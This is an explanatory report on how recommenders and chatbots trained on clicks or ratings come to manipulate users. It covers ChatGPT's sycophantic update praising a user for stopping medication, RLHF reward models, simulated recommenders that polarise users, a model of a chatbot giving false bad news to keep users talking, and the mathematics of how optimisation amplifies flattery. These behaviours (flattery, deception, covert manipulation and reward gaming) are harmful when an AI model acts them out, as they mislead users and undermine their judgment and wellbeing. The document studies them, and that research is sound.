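# How AI systems come to manipulate users when optimising engagement or ratings

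## What do engagement, ratings and manipulation mean here?

Many AI systems learn from their users' reactions. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the items in a social media feed or video app, learns from what its users click and watch. A chatbot such as ChatGPT learns partly from people's ratings of its replies. In both cases, developers train the system to raise a number that stands in for something they cannot measure directly, such as whether the person came away better informed. Sometimes the easiest way to raise the number is to manipulate the person, for instance by flattery or pressure, and training can produce this behaviour even though nobody asked for it.

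In spring 2025 a ChatGPT user told the chatbot that they had stopped taking their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening. According to CNN (2025), the chatbot replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, declined to comment on the exchange. The company did withdraw the update that users blamed for this sort of praise. A more useful reply would have asked what the medicine was for and whether a doctor knew, since stopping some drugs abruptly is dangerous, but it would have been less pleasant to read. Nobody outside the company knows how this user rated the exchange, but at that moment they would probably have given a thumbs-up to the warm reply over the more useful one. A rating given that soon can miss the effects of stopping a medicine, which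 may take weeks to appear.

### How developers train and update these systems

A recommender system uses a log of past behaviour, such as which posts a user opened and how long each video played. Developers train a model on this log to predict, for every item the system could show next, how likely the user is to click or how long they will watch. The system ranks the items by that prediction and shows the top ones. It then logs the user's reactions, and developers retrain the model on the updated log, so each version learns from people's responses to what earlier versions showed them.

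Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering reinforcement learning (RL) aimed at long-term metrics rather than the next click, originally in part to reduce clickbait. RL is training that makes outputs with a higher reward more likely. The reward is the number that training pushes the system to increase, and the policy is the rule the system learns for choosing outputs.

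A chatbot is trained in more stages. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, which contains plenty of human manipulation for the model to imitate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses written by people and existing models. After that, it trains the model with RL, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

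People cannot read and score millions of replies, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then use the reward model to score the chatbot's replies during training. The chatbot learns to maximise predicted approval, and where the prediction is wrong, it can learn to give replies that score well but that people would not approve of.

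OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. They cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The company has not published a formula, but a weighted sum is the simplest way to picture the total reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x*:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

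Each *r* is one signal and each *w* is its weight. Adding a signal dilutes the others unless someone adjusts the weights. The update that OpenAI withdrew added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

Before a release, the company also runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and staff compare the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which of two side-by-side replies users choose, and usage patterns. User reactions can therefore be used twice, as reward during training and as evidence in the decision to launch, and an update that flatters people can do well at both points.

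### Annotators, ratings and behaviour

"Human feedback" can mean different things. Some of it comes from annotators, whom developers pay to compare or score replies, usually against written guidelines. An annotator isn't deciding whether to stop taking a medicine, has no emotional stake in the answer, and can in principle check it. But checking is slow, and Carroll and colleagues mention that, as a result, language models may sound authoritative even when they are wrong, because annotators approve of confident wording.

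Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up, come from users, who know better than any annotator whether an answer fitted their situation. OpenAI found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users are also rating replies that may flatter them. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

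The third source is behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to give an opinion. Clicks, watch time, messages sent and days active all measure engagement, which is how much people use a product. Every user produces this data, including the many who never press a rating button.

Economists would call a rating a stated preference and a click a revealed one. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out weaknesses in both. People misreport what they want and their answers depend on how the question is worded, while their behaviour reflects only the options on offer. Neither signal normally captures what Ashton and Franklin call a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and watch time reflects only the enjoyment.

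### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

All of these signals are proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that developers use in place of what they actually want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Among an ordinary model's replies, ratings match quality reasonably well, because good answers please people. Training then reinforces anything that raises the rating, whether it makes answers better or just more pleasing. Once better answers become hard to find, more pleasing ones are an easier way to raise the rating, so the rating keeps rising while quality does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers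 were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

Goodhart's law does not specify how a score will diverge from quality. A chatbot might score higher by giving longer answers or neater formatting, which wastes some time but wrongs nobody. Identifying when the divergence amounts to manipulation requires a definition of manipulation.

### Four criteria for manipulation

Carroll and colleagues set out four criteria from which a definition of manipulation could be built: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They find difficulties with each and do not settle on one definition.

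A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram. The incentive exists if a path leads from the system's action, through a change in the user, to the reward. Engineers can alter this criterion more directly than the other three. But a system may have an incentive and never act on it because it lacks the data or ability, and a model that copies manipulative passages from its training text may manipulate someone without being rewarded for it.

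A system has intent, in the technical sense used here, if it behaves as though it were working out how its behaviour affects some objective. This criterion is meant to separate systematic patterns from flukes. One proposed test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence over the person. There is no agreed measure of intent, and whether software can have intent at all is also debated.

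Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They regard influence that people notice and willingly go along with as persuasion, and influence that people notice but do not assent to as coercion, which works by leaving someone only one acceptable choice. It is hard to say what has to be hidden, because a user may know that a feed adapts to them without knowing what it is optimising.

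Under one proposed definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Applying this to a feed means comparing how the user turned out with how they would have turned out with no feed or a different one, and any choice of baseline involves value judgments. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that would include a tutoring program that picks maths exercises in order to change what students believe, even though the students may well have asked for it.

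### Manipulation as hidden influence

Philosophers have mostly approached the question from the perspective of the person being influenced. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They consider influence covert when the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. Manipulation may also lead to financial loss, but they see the loss of autonomy as the deeper harm. Under this definition, deception, which plants a false belief, is one kind of manipulation.

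The table below applies the criteria and the philosophical account to three simple cases. It leaves out intent because readers cannot determine it from a single reply.

| Case | Incentive | Covertness | Harm | Hidden-influence account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive true argument | Possible | Low | None, if the argument is sound | Persuasion |
| A guilt-laden goodbye | Strong where time in the app counts | Low for the plea, higher for its purpose | Disputable | Not manipulation if the user sees what is going on |
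| Plain flattery | Strong where ratings count | High if the user takes it for an honest opinion | Depends on what the user does next | Manipulation if the user takes it for an honest opinion |

Suppose a chatbot accurately tells the user who stopped their medication that abrupt withdrawal can be risky, and the user decides to ring their doctor. The reply may well earn a good rating, but it works through the user's own assessment of the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this rational persuasion, in which the goal is open, the evidence is relevant, and the person changes their mind only if the evidence survives scrutiny. Giving someone true information doesn't always meet this standard. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and so tells you about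 recent crashes, all of them real. That person influences you by selecting which facts to mention, and if they hide their motive, the case fits the hidden-influence account too.

Accounts of manipulation disagree about guilt-laden replies to a goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports how often companion apps, which are chatbots marketed as friends or partners, answer a farewell with messages such as "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so longer sessions can bring in more revenue. The user can plainly see the plea, which is a difficulty for accounts that require manipulation to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same difficulty for guilt trips and nagging in general,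 which are hard to miss but commonly called manipulative. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer that if the daughter sees what her father is doing and cannot resist, he has coerced her. If she could resist but gives in anyway, she has acted for a bad reason, but the decision is still hers. Klenk's objection to the view as a whole matters more for software. If manipulation ceases once the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to educate users, which draws attention away from the manipulator. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method for its effect and disregards whether it shows the target any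 reason to do what the manipulator wants.

A goodbye message that training favours because it lengthens sessions fits the careless-influence account of manipulation well. A sound argument that training favours because it earns ratings also fits, since a system that optimises only for ratings would have produced a bad argument if bad ones had scored higher. Under a strict reading of the account, almost everything such a system writes would be manipulative. This is a reason to judge an influence by how it works on the person, and to treat why training selected it as a separate question.

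Flattery falls somewhere between the other two cases. When a chatbot calls an ordinary business plan brilliant, the user can see the praise but can't see that the chatbot would have said the same about a worse plan. The praise manipulates users who take it for an honest opinion, because it exploits their liking for approval without their knowing, but it doesn't manipulate users who take it for politeness.

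Researchers use the narrower term sycophancy for much of this behaviour. It means agreeing with or flattering a user in a way that compromises accuracy or good advice. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply must meet three conditions to count as sycophantic: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the reply shifts towards the cue; and the shift compromises accuracy, needed correction or independent judgment. Warmth alone does not qualify, and neither does changing an answer because of new evidence. The evidence that people can apply this test consistently is preliminary and comes from a 48-item pilot. The medication case, at least as press reports quoted it, clearly meets the conditions because the user announced a decision and the chatbot said it was proud, without asking a question or giving a warning. *Sycophantic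 Praise* (2026) distinguishes whether a model adopts the user's position from how highly it rates the position or the person, since a model can agree without praising, or the reverse.

### The sense used from here on

In this report, manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses the term similarly, for influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments and is often, but not always, covert. By this definition, the guilt-laden goodbye is manipulative even when the user sees through it, and flattery is manipulative when it replaces an honest assessment.

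The definition of manipulation used here does not require harm, incentive or intent. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process, the subversion of someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which may never occur, and the evidence for the two often differs in kind. Incentive helps explain why manipulation arises but does little to define it. Leaving out intent is more contentious, because Akbulut and colleagues require the manipulator to act deliberately. But requiring intent would settle in advance whether a system can manipulate people when nobody meant it to. Carroll and colleagues warn that without this requirement, a random slip could count as manipulation. A single odd reply proves little, so in practice the useful evidence concerns patterns that training strengthens.

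Some cases are hard to classify. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs may tell a smoker nothing new and work mainly through disgust, but they are not obviously manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The percentage of messages that a study counts as manipulative therefore depends on the definition it uses.

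## Why can maximising engagement reward changing the user?

A recommender system can get more clicks by becoming better at finding items a user already likes, or by changing the user into someone who clicks more or whose clicks are easier to predict. Training rewards only the number of clicks, so it can reinforce either method.

What the system shows a user today affects their beliefs, mood and tastes, which in turn affect what they will click on tomorrow. A policy that changes the user in ways that increase later engagement can therefore earn more reward than one that leaves them as they were.

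### States, actions and hidden tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, write this down as a Markov decision process, the standard model in RL for a series of choices. At time *t* the system is in a state *s*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. A transition function *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) gives the probability that it moves to the state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the system then receives a reward *R*. For a feed, the state is a record of the user's recent reactions, the action is the item shown, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

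R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next reaction matters.

The record of a user's reactions doesn't show the reasons for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice follows politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So a model of the user needs a hidden variable, θ, for the user's actual interests and opinions. θ influences the next click, and the items shown influence later values of θ. The system can get more clicks by changing θ without representing it, as long as it has enough experience to learn that some sequences of items lead to more clicks later.

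In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make the causal-diagram test from the previous section precise, so that developers can check a design before they build it. In their recommender example, the posts shown affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. They prove that an incentive to control those opinions is possible if and only if the diagram has a path to clicks that runs through them. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, the system can raise its click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

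The diagram shows where an incentive can exist but, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, not how strong it is. Drawing it also requires knowing in advance which variables affect which. *Discovering Agents* (2022) works through a recommender example in which, on one plausible interpretation, the system adapts to changes in how its recommendations influence people. The paper concludes that inferring incentives from such graphs may be unreliable.

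A system that has an incentive to change its users may not act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes users' opinions to raise long-term engagement, and they propose a test for it. The test compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same state, the system is exploiting its influence. Nobody can run this comparison on a live platform, but it is easy to run in a simulation.

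### Short and long horizons

Suppose a feed can show a user either balanced or provocative items for ten days. Balanced items earn 5 clicks a day, or 50 in total. Provocative items put the user off at first and earn 3 clicks a day for three days. By then the user's tastes have shifted, and provocative items earn 8 clicks a day for the remaining seven days, for a total of 9 + 56 = 65.

A system that optimises one day at a time compares 5 clicks from balanced items with 3 from provocative ones, and shows the balanced items. A system that optimises all ten days compares 50 clicks with 65 and shows the provocative items. The totals are level at 25 clicks after day five, so any horizon of six days or more favours changing the user. With discounting over the ten days, the system switches to provocative items when the discount factor γ rises above about 0.76. The two systems have the same users,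 items and definition of a click, and differ only in how many days they optimise over.

A short horizon does not make a system safe, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains. A longer horizon does make more kinds of influence possible, because an influence that takes twenty steps is out of reach for a system that plans ten. It also leaves more time for an early sacrifice to pay off, as in the ten-day example. The paper proves a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which a user can change once and never change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, changing the user becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

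But a longer horizon can also make a system account for the downsides of influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but later loses the platform some of the user's trust, so a system that optimises only the next step will show it, while one that optimises over a longer period may not. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for slow manipulation but can create an incentive for manipulation that works immediately.

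*RecoMind* (2025), which describes a method for training web-scale recommenders with RL, calls switching from existing industrial systems to RL for long-term metrics costly and risky.

### How selection brings the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that keeping every model short-sighted, and accepting some clickbait, can fail even if nobody changes the reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a news feed alters who visits or what visitors like. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would pick it up given enough training.

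Krueger and colleagues' simplest test for RL is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. They set the discount factor to 0, so only the current round's reward should count and the agent should defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

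They then added population-based training, a common method for tuning models. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the supposedly short-sighted agents often cooperated. Each learner was still adjusting to the immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored well and were copied. This happened even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current score is already higher.

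The researchers compared recommenders with and without this selection in a simulated news service, using 20 learners and 20 trials. Showing users a topic raised their interest in it, and users who got poor recommendations visited less. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, selection increased the drift among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time and reduced it among weaker ones. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the environment, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify it.

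The same reasoning seems to apply to companies' A/B tests, though Krueger and colleagues did not study them. If a company runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one that people use most, it is selecting for effects on users over the whole month, even if each version predicts only the next click.

Tastes can also move when no incentive is at work. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reuses the simulated news service and removes the system's incentive to control what users like. Preferences changed less, but they still drifted, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topic. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a formula for this sort of drift. They represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers *p* and an item's features as a list *q*, both scaled to length 1, and measure how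 much the user likes the item by the product *p*·*q*. After the user sees the item, their tastes become

p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. If η is 0.1 and a user only mildly likes an item, at 0.2 on a scale that runs up to 1, showing it twenty times raises the liking to about 0.81. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising ratings is almost trivial in such a world, since a system can choose any item the user slightly likes and repeat it. Keeping tastes roughly where they started is the harder task.

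### Simulated recommenders that shift their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard RL method would find a manipulative strategy by itself. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. It trained on five users. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and 10% for each of the others. When a partisan user saw an item from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on items from their own side tended to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research into polarisation on social media.

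The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, which those users rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which they clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not use the strategy on the centrist user, whose views it could not shift under the rule. The pattern also appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

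The polarising strategy brought only a small gain in clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it earned a similar number of clicks. Yet repeated training runs arrived at the polarising strategy. The reward doesn't include the harm to users, so training does not weigh that harm against even a slight gain in clicks.

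In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) asked what would happen if someone set out to shift users' political views on purpose. Each simulated user had a political position between −1 and 1, and content came in seven categories from far left to far right. Content close to a user's view attracted them and content far from it repelled them. Users who saw too much content they didn't click on could leave. Sparr trained three agents, rewarding one for any click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and one only for clicks on the three middle categories. He compared all three with random recommendations and a simple hand-written rule on the same 1,000 test users.

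| System | Clicks that earned points | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No training | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | No training | 61% | 20% |
| Trained agent | Any | 60% | 15% |
| Trained agent (polarising) | Far left and far right only | 59% | 18% |
| Trained agent (depolarising) | Three middle categories only | 51% | 23% |

The polarising agent pushed users into two clusters near −0.8 and 0.8. It often began with mild content, which built up the user's engagement, and then moved on to extreme content. The depolarising agent moved most users to near −0.25 and 0.25. Neither agent got more clicks than the one rewarded for any click, which moved users towards two moderate peaks rather than to the extremes.

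This qualifies the result of Kasirzadeh and Evans. A system that maximises clicks will polarise its users only if doing so yields more clicks overall, after accounting for clicks lost along the way and the risk that users leave. In one simulated world polarised users yielded slightly more clicks, and in the other they apparently didn't. Which world is closer to a real platform is an empirical question that no simulation can answer, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the users change. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) makes the general point that modelling choices critically shape what simulations find.

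Even simulators built from real usage data have this weakness. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) tests its method on one such simulator, KuaiSim, because live tests can be too expensive. It treats a click as the reward and models boredom with a penalty that ends sessions early when items are too alike. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that clicks in the same simulator vary little from one simulated user to another. Tests on users who respond almost identically can't show much about whether a system would find and exploit one person's weak points.

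Another difficulty with data from real users is telling whether the user has changed or the system has learned more about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a feed that has rarely shown someone a certain category and so has never learned that they like it. A temporary campaign shows them more of it, and the system learns from their reactions. Engagement can stay high after the campaign ends because the feed now reflects tastes the person already had, but it looks as though the campaign changed those tastes.

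### A chatbot that gains from false bad news

A chatbot can also raise engagement by changing what users believe about themselves. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional-support chatbot whose reward is 1 if the user keeps talking and 0 if they stop. The user is either in a bad state and needs support, or in a good state and does not. The chatbot knows which state the user is in, but the user knows only the probability *p* that it is bad. The user will keep talking if they think this probability is at least *x*. When *p* < *x*, a user will leave if the chatbot tells them nothing about their state.

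The developer fixes in advance how often the chatbot will say "bad state" in each situation, and the user knows this rule. The most profitable rule is always to tell users in a bad state the truth, and to give users in a good state false bad news with probability

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − x) / x]

Among 100 users with *p* at 20% and *x* at 50%, 20 need support, and the chatbot tells all of them that they are in a bad state. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 25%, so the chatbot tells 20 of the 80 who are fine the same thing. Users who get the message know it has a 50% chance of being true, which is just enough to keep them talking. The chatbot keeps 40 users talking, whereas honest messages would have kept 20. It sends fewer false alarms to more sceptical users, who have a higher *x*, because they would otherwise stop believing its messages.

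Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception need not leave users worse off. In their model, a user gains 1 − *x* by talking when they need support, *x* by leaving when they don't, and nothing from a wrong choice. In the example, the 100 users together gain 40 whether the chatbot is silent or uses the deceptive rule. Honest messages would have given them 50, since everyone would have chosen correctly, so the false alarms cancel the entire benefit that the chatbot's knowledge could have brought. The paper treats honesty as equivalent to silence because it assumes that users would not engage in either case, but by the model's own rule a user who receives a reliable warning would stay.

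The paper also argues that self-awareness protects people. If users' own sense of how they are is right 75% of the time, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 25% to about 8% for the message to convince even those who feel fine. That keeps about 27 of the 100 users, by the model's definition of engagement. However, the chatbot could keep 30 by aiming only to convince those who already feel low, which would let it send false bad news to 75% of the users who are well. Self-awareness therefore protects people who feel fine, but those who wrongly feel low may hear more false alarms than before.

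The model is theoretical and uses no data from real chatbots. It also makes the generous assumption that users know exactly how often the chatbot misleads them. Users who trusted it too much would be easier to retain.

### Which preferences should count?

In the ten-day feed example, the provocative policy won by 65 to 50, but its total combines clicks from before and after the system changed the user's tastes. Judged by the user's original tastes, provocative items would score 3 a day, or 30 over the ten days, well below the 50 for balanced items. Judged by the shifted tastes, the same provocative items would score 8 a day, or 80. The clicks alone do not determine which count is right.

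Carroll and colleagues formalise this problem. They replace the single reward function *R* with a family of functions *R*_θ, one for each state of mind θ the person could be in. In their main example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now rates this at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system scores each moment by how Bob rates it at the time, as recommenders trained with RL on clicks effectively do, converting him yields a net gain from the third step onwards.

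Counting only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to doubt. The approach can also change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would come to hate the life if he had it. A system that counted only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Counting only final preferences is worse, because the system can then do anything to people who will approve of it afterwards.

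Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, including ones that restrict the system to preferences a person would have developed without it. They find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful objective permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that test.

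The difficulty is partly that we can't tell from the numbers what kind of change is taking place. If the example were about piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, the same rewards could describe a good teacher, since a beginner may dislike practising and an accomplished player may love it. Ashton and Franklin think the missing information is what people want their own preferences to become, and how they are willing to have them changed. They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, but admit that a system could get round this by first influencing users' preferences about their own preferences.

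## How does training on ratings produce flattery?

A chatbot that learns from ratings can get higher ones by agreeing with what users already believe. That is easier than changing what users want, as a feed that learns from clicks can do to get more clicks. Suppose someone asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says they think it does. It doesn't, but some people will rate a friendly "yes" above a correction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how RLHF can turn a slight preference of this kind into frequent flattery. When raters favour agreement, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and optimisation then makes the replies it scores highly more common.

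### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies that paid annotators had compared for Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model using only these labels predicted the annotators' choices correctly 71.3% of the time. With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that annotators preferred a reply by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though being truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

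The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday use, because the crowd-workers couldn't look anything up and the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing.

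Raters who favour agreement may be rewarding a reply for confirming something true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this with an AI grader that also judged whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, annotators preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

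The datasets differed most where users were wrong. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, but favoured disagreement by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Raters' preference for flattery therefore depends on who they are and what developers ask them to judge.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to favour the reply that confirms it. ChatGPT users do both when they press the thumbs-up button. The Chatbot Arena figure for moral claims fits the conjecture, but the overall gap in that dataset is smaller than in the Anthropic data, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the conjecture.

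### From ratings to rewards

Developers usually train the reward model on the assumption that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

where r_a and r_b are the two rewards. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. Training works backwards from the choices to the gap. If raters choose a reply that endorses a false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

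Real replies vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs of one endorsing and one correcting reply. If the average is positive, the reward model scores endorsing replies higher on average. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that can match them exactly. With an imperfect reward model, the raters' bias must outweigh the model's errors.

The reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often than not. For nine in ten endorsing replies, suppose raters choose the reply over a correction 60% of the time. The remaining tenth are absurd, and raters choose them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average.

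### How optimisation amplifies the reward

In RLHF, developers train the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model they started with. If training succeeds perfectly, the new probability of each reply *y* to a prompt *x* is

new(y | x) = old(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The number β controls how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

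Suppose 30% of a model's replies to some prompt endorse a false belief and receive a reward of 1, while the other 70% correct it and receive 0. At β = 1, the endorsing replies have a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and the correcting replies keep their weight of 0.7. Endorsing replies then make up 0.82/1.52, or about 54%, of the total. At β = 2, they make up about 76%.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot, by generating *N* replies and showing the user the one with the highest reward. With four replies, the user sees a correction only if all four are corrections, which happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, so best-of-4 sampling also raises the endorsing share to 76%.

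The same procedures reduce flattery if replies that correct the false belief score 1 and replies that endorse it score 0. The table shows both cases, along with a model that rarely endorses the false belief to begin with.

| Share of replies that endorse the false belief | Starts at 30%, endorsing earns 1 | Starts at 30%, correcting earns 1 | Starts at 1%, endorsing earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 30% | 30% | 1% |
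| β = 1 | 54% | 14% | 3% |
| β = 2 | 76% | 5% | 7% |
| Best of 4 | 76% | 1% | 4% |

A reward gap of 1 implies a strong bias among raters, but harder optimisation can make up for a weaker one. With the slight 55% preference, which gives a gap of 0.2, the endorsing share reaches only 34% at β = 1, but 54% at β = 5 and 76% at β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards of any size. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The share of endorsing replies changes by

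Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's replies. Flattery increases exactly when endorsing replies have a higher average value of e^(β·r) than correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting)

where *p* is the starting share of endorsing replies. So under weak optimisation, flattery rises if endorsing replies earn more on average.

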